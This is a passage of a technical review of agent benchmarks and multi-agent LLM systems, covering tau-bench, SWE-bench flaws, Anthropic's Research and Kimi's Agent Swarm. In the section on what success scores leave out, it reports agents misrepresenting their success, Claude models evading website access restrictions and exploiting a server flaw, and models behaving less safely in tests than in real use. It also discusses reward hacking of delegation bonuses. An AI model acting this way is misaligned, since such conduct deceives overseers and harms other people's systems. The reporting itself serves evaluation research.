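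Bandi and colleagues also used an automated system to classify roughly 6,900 failures. Only 36.7% involved the tool calls, such as choosing the wrong tool or giving it bad arguments. In the rest, the model misunderstood the task, stopped too early or drew the wrong conclusion from its results. Claude Opus 4.6 failed about 8% of all tasks by stopping early, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, fewer than 1%. But failures from misreading or wrongly combining the results rose from about 2% of tasks to 5%, and the overall pass rate improved only from 76.8% to 79.1%. Perhaps the tasks the older model stopped early on were hard, and the newer model got further before failing.

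*MCP-Atlas* shows the model at most 37 tools per task, so it doesn't test the largest catalogues. Another benchmark, Toolathlon, covers 604 tools but has only 108 tasks.

### Do better models need less scaffolding?

Tool search was nearly as useful for Anthropic's newer model as for its older one, in proportion to the errors each made without it. In Anthropic's results, it removed about 49% of Opus 4's errors and 42% of Opus 4.5's. The gain in points fell from 25 to 8.6, which gives some support to the view that much of this machinery might become unnecessary as models improve, but Opus 4.5 also had less room to improve.

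Willison (2025), a software developer commenting on Anthropic's proposal, no longer uses MCP with coding agents and finds command-line programs and code libraries more effective. A coding agent may gain little from a separate list of tools because it can already run commands, and models' training data includes many examples of common command-line programs.

Training can't give a model access to outside systems. A model can learn how email works, but its weights can't contain a message that arrived this morning, and it needs a connection to the mail system to send a reply. Even a model that reasons well may not use the access it has. OpenAI's o3 Pro, which does well on maths and coding benchmarks, passed only 44.5% of the *MCP-Atlas* tasks and called no tools in 40% of its failures.

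This reply shows that agents need some connection to outside systems, but it doesn't have to be MCP, since Willison's command-line programs also provide one. MCP's advantage is probably greatest where a company wants to limit what an agent can do, because a server can offer each user only the tools they are permitted to use, however capable the model is.

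## Testing tool use for reliability: τ-bench

*MCP-Atlas* measures whether an agent can complete a task with real tools. A company that lets an agent change customers' orders also needs it to follow company rules and to succeed nearly every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, designed *τ-bench* to test for both.

### A customer, a policy and a database

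In τ-bench, the agent works for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has a written policy and a set of tools that read or change a database. Another language model, GPT-4, plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see.

In one task, a customer named Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange two items from a delivered order for a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. The shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to find out every item he wants to exchange before it calls the exchange tool.

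GPT-4o, acting as the agent, confirmed Rossi's identity from his name and postcode, then looked up the order and the available keyboards. None had everything he wanted, so he settled for one without a backlight. The agent described the exchange, asked him to confirm it and called the tool. Rossi then brought up the thermostat. The agent found a suitable one, but the order's status had changed from "delivered" to "exchange requested", and the tool accepts only delivered orders. Rossi's first message had mentioned "a couple of exchanges", so the agent could have asked about the second item before making the first exchange.

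When a conversation ends, a program computes the score:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

Here $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would have produced, and 0 otherwise. $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. For example, a customer called Mei Davis asks how much each of two options would save, so the messages must include "54.04" and "41.64". The agent that served Rossi scored 0, even though it exchanged the keyboard correctly.

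This grader is fast and doesn't need a judge model, but it only works if each task has a single correct outcome. To find ambiguous instructions, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked those that the agent rarely or never solved. The grader can also pass bad work. An agent that returns an item without asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but still leaves the database in the correct state. If the policy requires the agent to refuse a request, an agent that does nothing may pass.

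GPT-4o was the best model in the original tests, solving 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Removing the policy from its prompt lowered its retail score by only 4.4 percentage points, so common sense was probably enough for most of the retail tasks it solved. On the airline tasks, which have more arbitrary rules about things like baggage, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8% in the same experiment.

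### Customers who can act

In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything, but in technical support the customer often has to do part of the work, such as turning off airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lets the simulated customer act too, in a new set of tasks about mobile phones. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records, and the customer has 30 tools for a mock phone. For instance, the agent can enable roaming on the customer's account, but it has to persuade the customer to change the phone's settings.

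Each task combines several small faults. For each fault, the researchers wrote one function that creates it, one that fixes it and one that checks the result. Combining the faults gave 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114.

GPT-4.1 solved 74% of the retail tasks, 56% of the airline tasks and 34% of the phone tasks. To find out how much of the difficulty came from guiding the customer, Barres and colleagues also let the agent operate the phone itself. This raised GPT-4.1's score by 18 points and that of OpenAI's o4-mini by 25. However, in this setup the agent also received a written summary of the problem and the criteria for success, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions.

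In March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which corrects some existing tasks and adds two kinds of test. In one, the agent must search a large collection of a bank's documents while serving a customer. In the other, it talks to the customer by voice.

By spring 2026, the best text models on Sierra's chart (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) scored about 85%, compared with 54% for GPT-4.1. The best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Developers have released stronger models since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

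### The chance of succeeding every time

An agent with an average score of 85% might fail the same 15% of tasks every time, or occasionally fail any of them. To distinguish these cases, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The more common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test ten versions of a program and keep one that works, but a customer usually gets only one attempt.

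If the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then pass^k is the average of $p_i^k$. Suppose an agent has an average success rate of 0.9. If all its tasks are equally hard, then

$$\text{pass}^8 = 0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

If it always solves half the tasks and solves the other half with probability 0.8, the average is still 0.9, but

$$\text{pass}^8 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.0^8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^8) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.168) \approx 0.58$$

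If an agent always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^8 is 0.9. For a given average score, pass^8 is lowest when all tasks are equally hard, so an agent that averages 85% can have a pass^8 anywhere from 0.27 to 0.85.

In practice, researchers don't know $p_i$. They run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and estimate its pass^k as

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

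This is the fraction of possible groups of $k$ trials that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten trials and $k = 8$, there are 45 possible groups, and 9 of them leave out the failure, so the estimate is 0.20. Computing $(9/10)^8$ would give 0.43, but that method overestimates on average, because a lucky set of trials raises the result more than an unlucky one lowers it.

GPT-4o solved 61% of the retail tasks on average, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If the tasks had all been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. A company that could predict which tasks the agent solves reliably could leave those to the agent and send the rest to its staff.

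### Do small errors rule out long tasks?

Similar arithmetic lies behind a common argument that agents can't do long tasks on their own. If an agent makes an error with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and any error ruins the task, then the chance of completing $n$ steps is

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-\epsilon)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the agent completes about half of 69-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and about 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks.

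The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the agent never recovers from them, and that every step carries the same risk. Real errors tend to cluster. Suppose an agent makes no errors in half of its runs, and errs on 2% of steps in the other half because it has misunderstood a tool. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks. GPT-4o's failures on τ-bench are similarly concentrated in certain tasks.

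Recovering from errors probably matters more. If the agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage. It then completes 90% of 100-step tasks and about half of 690-step tasks. Success still declines as tasks get longer, but ten times more slowly than without repairs.

To recover from an error, an agent needs some sign that it has made one and a way to undo it. A coding agent often has both, since a failed test can reveal the error and the agent can restore the old file. The agent serving Rossi had neither, because the first exchange went through without an error message, and by the time the second one failed, the agent couldn't reverse the first.

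Steps also differ in risk. Looking up the wrong order usually does no harm, while exchanging the wrong item can ruin the task, so counting every tool call exaggerates the danger. But later steps may be harder because the agent has a longer history to keep track of. In *τ²-Bench*, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini solved almost none of the phone tasks that needed more than seven actions. Compounding error may explain this, but the longer tasks were also harder in other ways. Problems with picture messages took six actions on average, compared with 2.3 for problems with basic service, and the agent often had to fix the basic service first.

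An agent with a fixed rate of unrepaired errors can't work reliably for very long. But halving that rate doubles the length of task the agent can manage, and time horizons have grown as models have improved.

### How benchmarks go wrong

Sometimes an agent fails a task because the simulated customer made a mistake. Barres and colleagues reviewed conversations by hand and found customer errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of phone ones. Most errors did no harm, but they made the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations respectively. With that simulator, even a perfect agent would score about 87% on the airline tasks. The phone customers made fewer errors, probably because their tools limited what they could do.

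Scores can also be too high. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed one scaffold's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the scaffold's worked examples included tasks from the test.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test for coding agents, had both kinds of problem. Each task gives the agent a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent edits the code, and the grader runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500. Three people checked each task, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still estimated that 5–10% had errors.

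The true figure was probably higher. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs but the task describes only one. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit selected tasks that were difficult for o3, but the roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500.

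OpenAI also found that the training data for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had included some of the tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 could reproduce one fix exactly from a short hint. In another task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that wasn't in the task description, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter in a later version.

Scores kept rising after OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026. On September 1, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard with 97.0%. An agent that failed all 82 flawed tasks could score no more than about 84%, so Claude Opus 5 must have passed most of them. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the solutions, and we can't distinguish these from skill at fixing bugs by the score alone. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models, and Epoch AI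 labels it "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI later found that roughly 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also flawed and withdrew its recommendation, according to The Decoder. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### What a success score leaves out

A patch can pass every test and still be poor work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches that had passed the automated grader. The maintainers would have rejected many of them.

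Success scores also usually don't measure wasted effort, such as Search-R1's unnecessary third search. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 191 long tasks, each with a human-made map of the evidence an agent might need. The benchmark gives credit for tool calls that obtain this evidence or help later calls obtain it.

An agent may also report success when it has failed. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent reported converting a set of tests, although it had deleted a test it couldn't get to work.

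More seriously, τ-bench doesn't measure what an agent does to other people's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around restrictions on real websites. Some got data that a website had restricted to paying users or people with an access token. Others used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their own web tool, submitted sensitive forms when they shouldn't have, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, but the report doesn't estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

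A grader that checked only whether the agent had obtained the data would count getting around the fee as a success. τ-bench partly guards against this by failing any task in which the agent makes an unauthorised change to the database. But this works only because the benchmark's designers know what the whole database should contain at the end, and nobody has a comparable record of what the internet should contain after a task.

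Developers can test separately whether agents respect restrictions, but agents may behave differently in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six behaved less safely in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

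## A lead agent with subagents: Anthropic's Research and Kimi's Agent Swarm

All the agents described so far work alone. If a job has many independent parts, such as looking up the directors of dozens of companies, a single agent works through them one after another while its context window fills up. Several agents could work on the parts at the same time, each in its own context window.

In the first multi-agent systems, developers decided in advance which agent would do what. CAMEL (2023) had one model instance play a user who gives instructions and another play the assistant who carries them out. MetaGPT (2023) gave instances software-company jobs such as product manager, architect and engineer. AutoGen, from Microsoft, let developers define their own agents and the conversations between them. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that fixed teams are fairly easy to control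 and analyse but don't adapt well to new kinds of task. In more recent systems, a lead agent puts the team together during the task.

### Anthropic's Research

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes Research, a Claude feature that answers complicated questions by searching the web and a user's documents.

The lead agent first makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the scaffold cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, typically three to five at once, and gives each one an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the boundaries of its task. Each subagent searches in its own context, evaluates the results and searches again. The lead agent combines what the subagents send back and decides whether to start more of them. Once the lead agent has enough material, a separate citation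 agent finds the source for each claim in the report.

One test task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent and its subagents found the answers by dividing up the companies, while a single agent that searched for one thing at a time failed.

Dividing a task well was difficult. When the lead agent gave short instructions like "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others did the same work on the supply chains of 2025. Early versions also started 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic dealt with these problems mainly by rewriting the prompts, so much of how the lead agent delegates comes from instructions people wrote. The prompts now instruct it to use one agent for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

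The lead agent also has to wait for every subagent in a batch to finish, so one slow search can hold up the whole system. During that wait, the lead agent can't redirect the subagents, and they can't coordinate with each other. Even so, running subagents and tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

### More agents or more tokens?

On an internal Anthropic test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%. Anthropic doesn't give the two scores, but this must be a relative gain, such as a rise from 40% to 76%, unless the single agent scored below 10%.

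The team also used far more compute. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, which is nearly 4 times as many as a single agent.

Anthropic also analysed results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. A system that uses four times as many tokens should therefore do better even if dividing the work contributes nothing. Anthropic itself attributes most of the success of multi-agent systems to the extra tokens they can use on a problem.

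The 80% figure is a correlation and comes from a different benchmark than the 90.2% figure, so it doesn't prove that collaboration is useless. How much a token helps also depends on the model. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget.

A single agent may also be unable to make good use of four times as many tokens, because its context window fills up. Separate contexts would then be a real advantage, although a single agent that summarises its history and carries on might achieve the same thing with less compute. A compute-matched comparison could help separate these explanations, but Anthropic doesn't report one.

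### Starting a subagent as a learned action

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its open model Kimi K2.5 to delegate instead of relying on rules in a prompt. The model, released in January 2026, has an Agent Swarm mode in which it can start up to 100 subagents and make up to 1,500 tool calls on one task.

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the technical report, explains the training. The lead agent has tools for creating subagents and giving them tasks, so reinforcement learning can make it more or less likely to start a subagent, as with any other tool call.

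Training changes only the lead agent's weights. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and training treats their output as the lead agent's observations, much as Search-R1 treated search results. If the subagents also learned from the shared reward, a correct final answer would reinforce any mistakes they had made, as with Search-R1's needless search. Keeping the subagents fixed also makes training more stable, because the lead agent doesn't have to adapt to changes in them. However, the subagents don't learn to write better reports for the lead agent.

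The reward has three terms:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the result of the whole task. The first, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, is a bonus for starting subagents. The Kimi Team added it because lead agents tended to revert to doing everything themselves, presumably since they delegated badly at first and got lower rewards when they tried.

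A bonus for starting subagents can lead to reward hacking, since the lead agent can collect it by starting dozens of them with pointless tasks. The middle term, $r_{\text{finish}}$, therefore rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The lead agent could still exploit both bonuses by handing out trivial tasks. But their weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

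The training tasks also favour delegation. They include searching many sources, analysing long documents and downloading in large batches, all of which a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel.

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained lead agent, but treats Moonshot's figures as company claims that nobody has reproduced. Zhang divides a lead agent's job into five decisions: when to start a subagent, which agent to give a task to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. None of the 84 works in the survey explicitly trained the decision to stop.

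### Critical steps

If each agent's steps take about the same time, the time a team needs depends on its slowest member. The Kimi Team measures this with "critical steps". Divide a run into stages $t = 1, \dots, T$. In stage $t$ the lead agent takes $m_t$ steps, usually one, and may start a group of subagents, where subagent $i$ takes $s_{t,i}$ steps. The number of critical steps is then

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(m_t + \max_i s_{t,i}\right)$$

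Suppose the lead agent takes three steps, the third of which starts three subagents. They take 10, 12 and 20 steps in parallel, and the lead agent then takes two more steps to combine their results. The total amount of work is

$$3 + (10 + 12 + 20) + 2 = 47 \text{ steps}$$

but only the longest subagent counts towards the critical path:

$$3 + \max(10, 12, 20) + 2 = 25 \text{ steps}$$

The run therefore takes a little over half as long as running all 47 steps in sequence. If the lead agent had divided the same work evenly, with 14 steps for each subagent, the critical path would have been 19 steps. Adding a fourth subagent that takes 15 steps wouldn't change the length of the path, because the 20-step subagent would still finish last.

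The Kimi Team limits critical steps instead of total steps in both training and evaluation. This rewards the lead agent for dividing work evenly, but the fourth subagent's 15 steps add nothing to the critical-step count. A user who pays by the token would still pay for them.

### What the swarm gained

The technical report compares the swarm with a single Kimi K2.5 on three tests. In WideSearch, the agent has to collect large tables of facts from the web, and missing or wrong entries lower the score. Moonshot designed the tasks in its in-house test to reward parallel work.

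| Test | Single agent | Single agent that clears its context | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | – | 79.0% |
| In-house swarm test | 41.6% | – | 58.3% |

The report gives the swarm's gain on BrowseComp as 17.8 percentage points. But a single agent that discarded its accumulated history when its context filled up scored 74.9%, just 3.5 points below the swarm. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from dealing with a full context window, and one agent can do much of that alone. The swarm did reach its higher score in fewer critical steps.

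None of these comparisons used equal compute. In the swarm's BrowseComp runs, the lead agent could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100, according to Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K2.5*.

Speed is a stronger argument for the swarm. On WideSearch, it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, and the advantage grew with the target score. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time rose from about 1.8 to more than 7 units, and the swarm's from about 0.6 to 1.6. The technical report describes this as a reduction in execution time, while the launch announcement gives the same 3 to 4.5 times as a reduction in critical steps and infers the time saving from that. The two measures would differ if, for example, running many subagents at once slowed the servers.

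In April 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Three months later, Moonshot's next model scored far higher on BrowseComp than the first swarm had. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports 91.2% with a scaffold that condenses the history, and 90.4% with a million-token context window and no condensing. Moonshot mentions no swarm in this test. Kimi K3 is also much larger than K2.5, so the longer window can't explain the whole gain, but a team of subagents that helps one model may add little to the next.

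### How well current models lead

Moonshot tested its own model in its own scaffold. Gao and colleagues tested ten models as the lead agent in the same kind of team, on 400 tasks of eight types. The lead agent couldn't use tools or answer by itself. It had to start subagents, chosen from a pool of six mostly small models, and work with what they returned.

In one task, Treasure Hunt, the lead agent commands a base on a map that it can't see. It creates scouts, which explore, collect keys and open chests, and slower carriers, which bring the chests back. A chest counts only if it reaches the base. The best lead agent, GPT-5.4, recovered about 10% of the treasure by value, and two models recovered none. GPT-5.4 scored 88% on another task, downloading sets of files from a mock website full of drafts and duplicates. Its average over all eight task types was 50.5%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with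 43.5%.

Kimi K2.5 came ninth of the ten models, with 32.8%, although it ran more subagents at once than any other. The pool didn't include Kimi's own subagents, and the scaffold differed from the one it was trained with. Kimi evidently kept its tendency to delegate in the new setting but lost most of the benefit.

Gao and colleagues measured whether parallel work saves time with a ratio they call parallelism gain:

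$$\text{gain} = \frac{T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{tool}}}{T_{\text{wall}}}$$

The numerator is the total time of all model and tool calls, and the denominator is the time the user waits. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain, though it ran only a moderate number of subagents at a time, and Kimi's gain was no higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Starting more subagents saves little time if they wait for each other or repeat each other's work.

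Even a high gain doesn't guarantee that a team is faster than one agent. Suppose a single agent finishes a task in an hour, and a team of four also takes an hour, with calls that add up to four hours. The team's gain is 4, but the user waits just as long and pays about four times as much.

A judge model also scored how well the lead agents divided tasks, delegated them and combined the results. The lead agents scored lowest on combining results, especially when they ran on weaker models. This weakness is serious because the user sees only the combined answer.

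Most of the benchmark's comparisons with single agents put a strong lead agent against a small model working alone, so they are weak evidence about the effect of teamwork. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both roles. It averaged 33.1% as a lead agent and 23.8% alone, but as a lead agent it did worse than it did alone on two of the eight task types, downloading files and finding the causes of software failures. Part of the gain came from a larger budget. On writing long surveys, Haiku scored 26.2 alone, 31.3 alone with the team's budget and 40.5 with the team. Some of the remaining difference may come from the other models in the pool.

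Lead agents can also learn from experience without training. Gao and colleagues had a model summarise GPT-5.4's earlier runs into advice, which they added to the lead agent's prompt. This raised GPT-5.4's score on long surveys from 48.2 to 54.7 and Haiku's from 40.5 to 51.4. But advice from a different type of task could lower scores. Haiku's score on wide web searches fell from 19.1 to 11.4 when it used lessons from reading long documents.

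### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest publicly described team worked on mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, showing that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

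OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on September 1 the company set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others. The agents worked in groups and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to disprove it.

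Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids with no viscosity or outside force, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them this solution to start from. Staff later used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the run. The group that solved the problem had about 10,000 agents working at once and produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

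The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents shared this equally, each wrote 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would total about 100 years of agent time.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote for all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million.

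After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The written version, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, runs to well over 100 pages and would take human experts a long time to check. With the Lean version, they mainly have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The checker established that the finished proof was correct, but OpenAI describes this as a separate stage, so the agents presumably had to judge most of their ideas by other means during the search.

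A reliable checker also makes it worthwhile to run many agents, even if they never cooperate. Only one attempt has to succeed, as with the pass@k measure described earlier. If each of 10,000 independent attempts had a 0.05% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{10{,}000} \approx 99.3\%$$

The agents exchanged messages, and the successful group had received ideas from others, so cooperation probably helped. But OpenAI hasn't reported how the same model does on this problem with 100 agents, or with 10,000 that can't communicate. People also chose the problem, moved the agents and decided when to spread ideas between groups, so the team didn't manage itself.

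According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took on the problem after learning of a method he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem, but OpenAI denies this.

### The case against splitting work

The day before Anthropic described its Research system, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued against building such systems. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines asking a team of agents to build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. The lead agent assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. The lead agent then has to combine two parts that don't fit together.

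Giving both subagents the original request would prevent some of these misunderstandings, but the bird and the background could still have different visual styles. Every action involves small decisions that nobody specified, and agents that can't see each other's work will make conflicting ones. Yan concluded that agents should share their full histories, not just messages, and that the simplest way to do this is to use a single agent. For very long tasks, Yan suggested adding a model that condenses the history.

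This conflicts with Anthropic's position less than it might seem. Research subagents mostly read, and two of them can read different web pages without interfering with each other. Anthropic warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that tasks with many dependencies between agents are poorly suited to teams. At the time, Claude Code's subagents usually just answered questions and left the code to the main agent, a design Yan cited with approval.

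Ten months later, Yan (2026) partly changed position in *Multi-Agents*. Cognition now uses several agents on the same task, but usually lets only one of them write. A second agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The review works best when the reviewer hasn't seen the coding agent's history, contrary to the earlier advice to share everything. Yan thinks this is because models reason less well with long contexts, and because a reviewer that doesn't know the instructions is more likely to question them. Yan doesn't say how many of these bugs the coding agent would have found by using the same number of tokens to reread its own work.

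Cognition also let a cheaper model consult a stronger one when it got stuck. The first version didn't work well, because the cheaper model couldn't detect when it needed help. The arrangement worked better with two strong models, such as Claude and GPT, which could pass each subtask to whichever was better at it.

For larger jobs, a manager Devin now divides the work among several others. This loosens the single-writer rule, and Yan reports that it took a lot of effort. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they hadn't read and assumed the other agents knew what they knew. Agents didn't pass on discoveries that affected the rest of the team unless Cognition specifically got them to.

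Yan still regards unstructured swarms, in which agents negotiate freely, as "mostly a distraction". Teams of agents had by then built a web browser and a compiler, but Yan argues that, unlike most software, such projects have a simple test of success. A program can check whether a compiler translates code correctly, but not whether a bird and a background belong in the same game. The Navier–Stokes run, five months later, had an even clearer test than the browser or the compiler.

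## When more agents help or hurt: a comparison of 260 configurations

Anthropic, Moonshot and Cognition each described their own systems, mostly on tasks that suited them. Kim and colleagues ran a broader comparison. The 2026 version of their study covers a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Testing all nine models in these five setups on four of the benchmarks gave 180 configurations. The other two benchmarks added 80, using eight models because Anthropic had withdrawn one by then.

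### Who talks to whom

The structures differ in which agents exchange messages and how the final answer is produced. The last column of the table gives the average number of turns per task, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response.

| Structure | Who exchanges messages | Where the answer comes from | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | The agent | 7.2 |
| Independent | Nobody (three agents work alone) | The three outputs, joined together | 11.4 |
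| Centralized | A lead agent with each of three subagents | The lead agent | 27.7 |
| Decentralized | Each of three agents with the other two | Consensus after three rounds of debate | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | A lead agent with its subagents, and to a limited extent the subagents with each other | The lead agent | 44.3 |

Anthropic's Research and Kimi's Agent Swarm are both centralized. This study tests a weak version of an independent team, because the team joins its three outputs without comparing them. Letting the agents vote might work better.

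Coordination overhead is the number of extra turns a team takes, relative to a single agent. For a centralized team it is

$$O = \frac{T_{\text{team}} - T_{\text{single}}}{T_{\text{single}}} = \frac{27.7 - 7.2}{7.2} \approx 285\%$$

That is 3.8 times as many turns as a single agent takes, close to the token ratio Anthropic reported for its own teams. A hybrid team has an overhead of 515%.

### Gains on finance, losses on crafting

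Averaged over all the benchmarks and structures, using a team changed the score by −0.3%. This average hides very large differences between tasks.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web browsing) | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
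| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| PlanCraft (sequential planning) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |

The percentage changes are relative to the starting scores. Centralized teams raised the finance score from 34.9% to 63.1%, while the 9.2% gain on web browsing was only about three percentage points.

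In PlanCraft, the agent has to make objects in the game Minecraft, such as a diorite wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, which needs six blocks of diorite, moved the blocks onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In a centralized team, one subagent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Only the third did anything useful, because looking up the recipe takes a single step and all the agents can see the inventory. The other two only produced messages for the team to read. Working in parallel couldn't save time either, because an agent can't place the blocks before it knows the recipe.

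In the finance example, which involves a merger, a single agent searched for news, then looked through company filings, and used its remaining turns to move from source to source without covering enough of them. A centralized team gave regulation and news to one subagent, the filings to another and the effects on the companies' operations to a third. Each subagent could start without the others' results, and the lead agent only had to combine their three reports.

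It is hard to tell how much of the finance gain comes from dividing the work, because the teams probably used more compute. Kim and colleagues meant to give the single agent extra rounds, which should have prevented this, and in places they describe the token budgets as equal. But they limited a single agent to 10 steps, while the three subagents in a centralized team could take up to 45 in total. Centralized teams also succeeded about as often as single agents overall but had only a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. A financial question that takes an expert 15 to 30 minutes could easily need more than 10 steps, and a single agent allowed 45 might have closed part of the gap.

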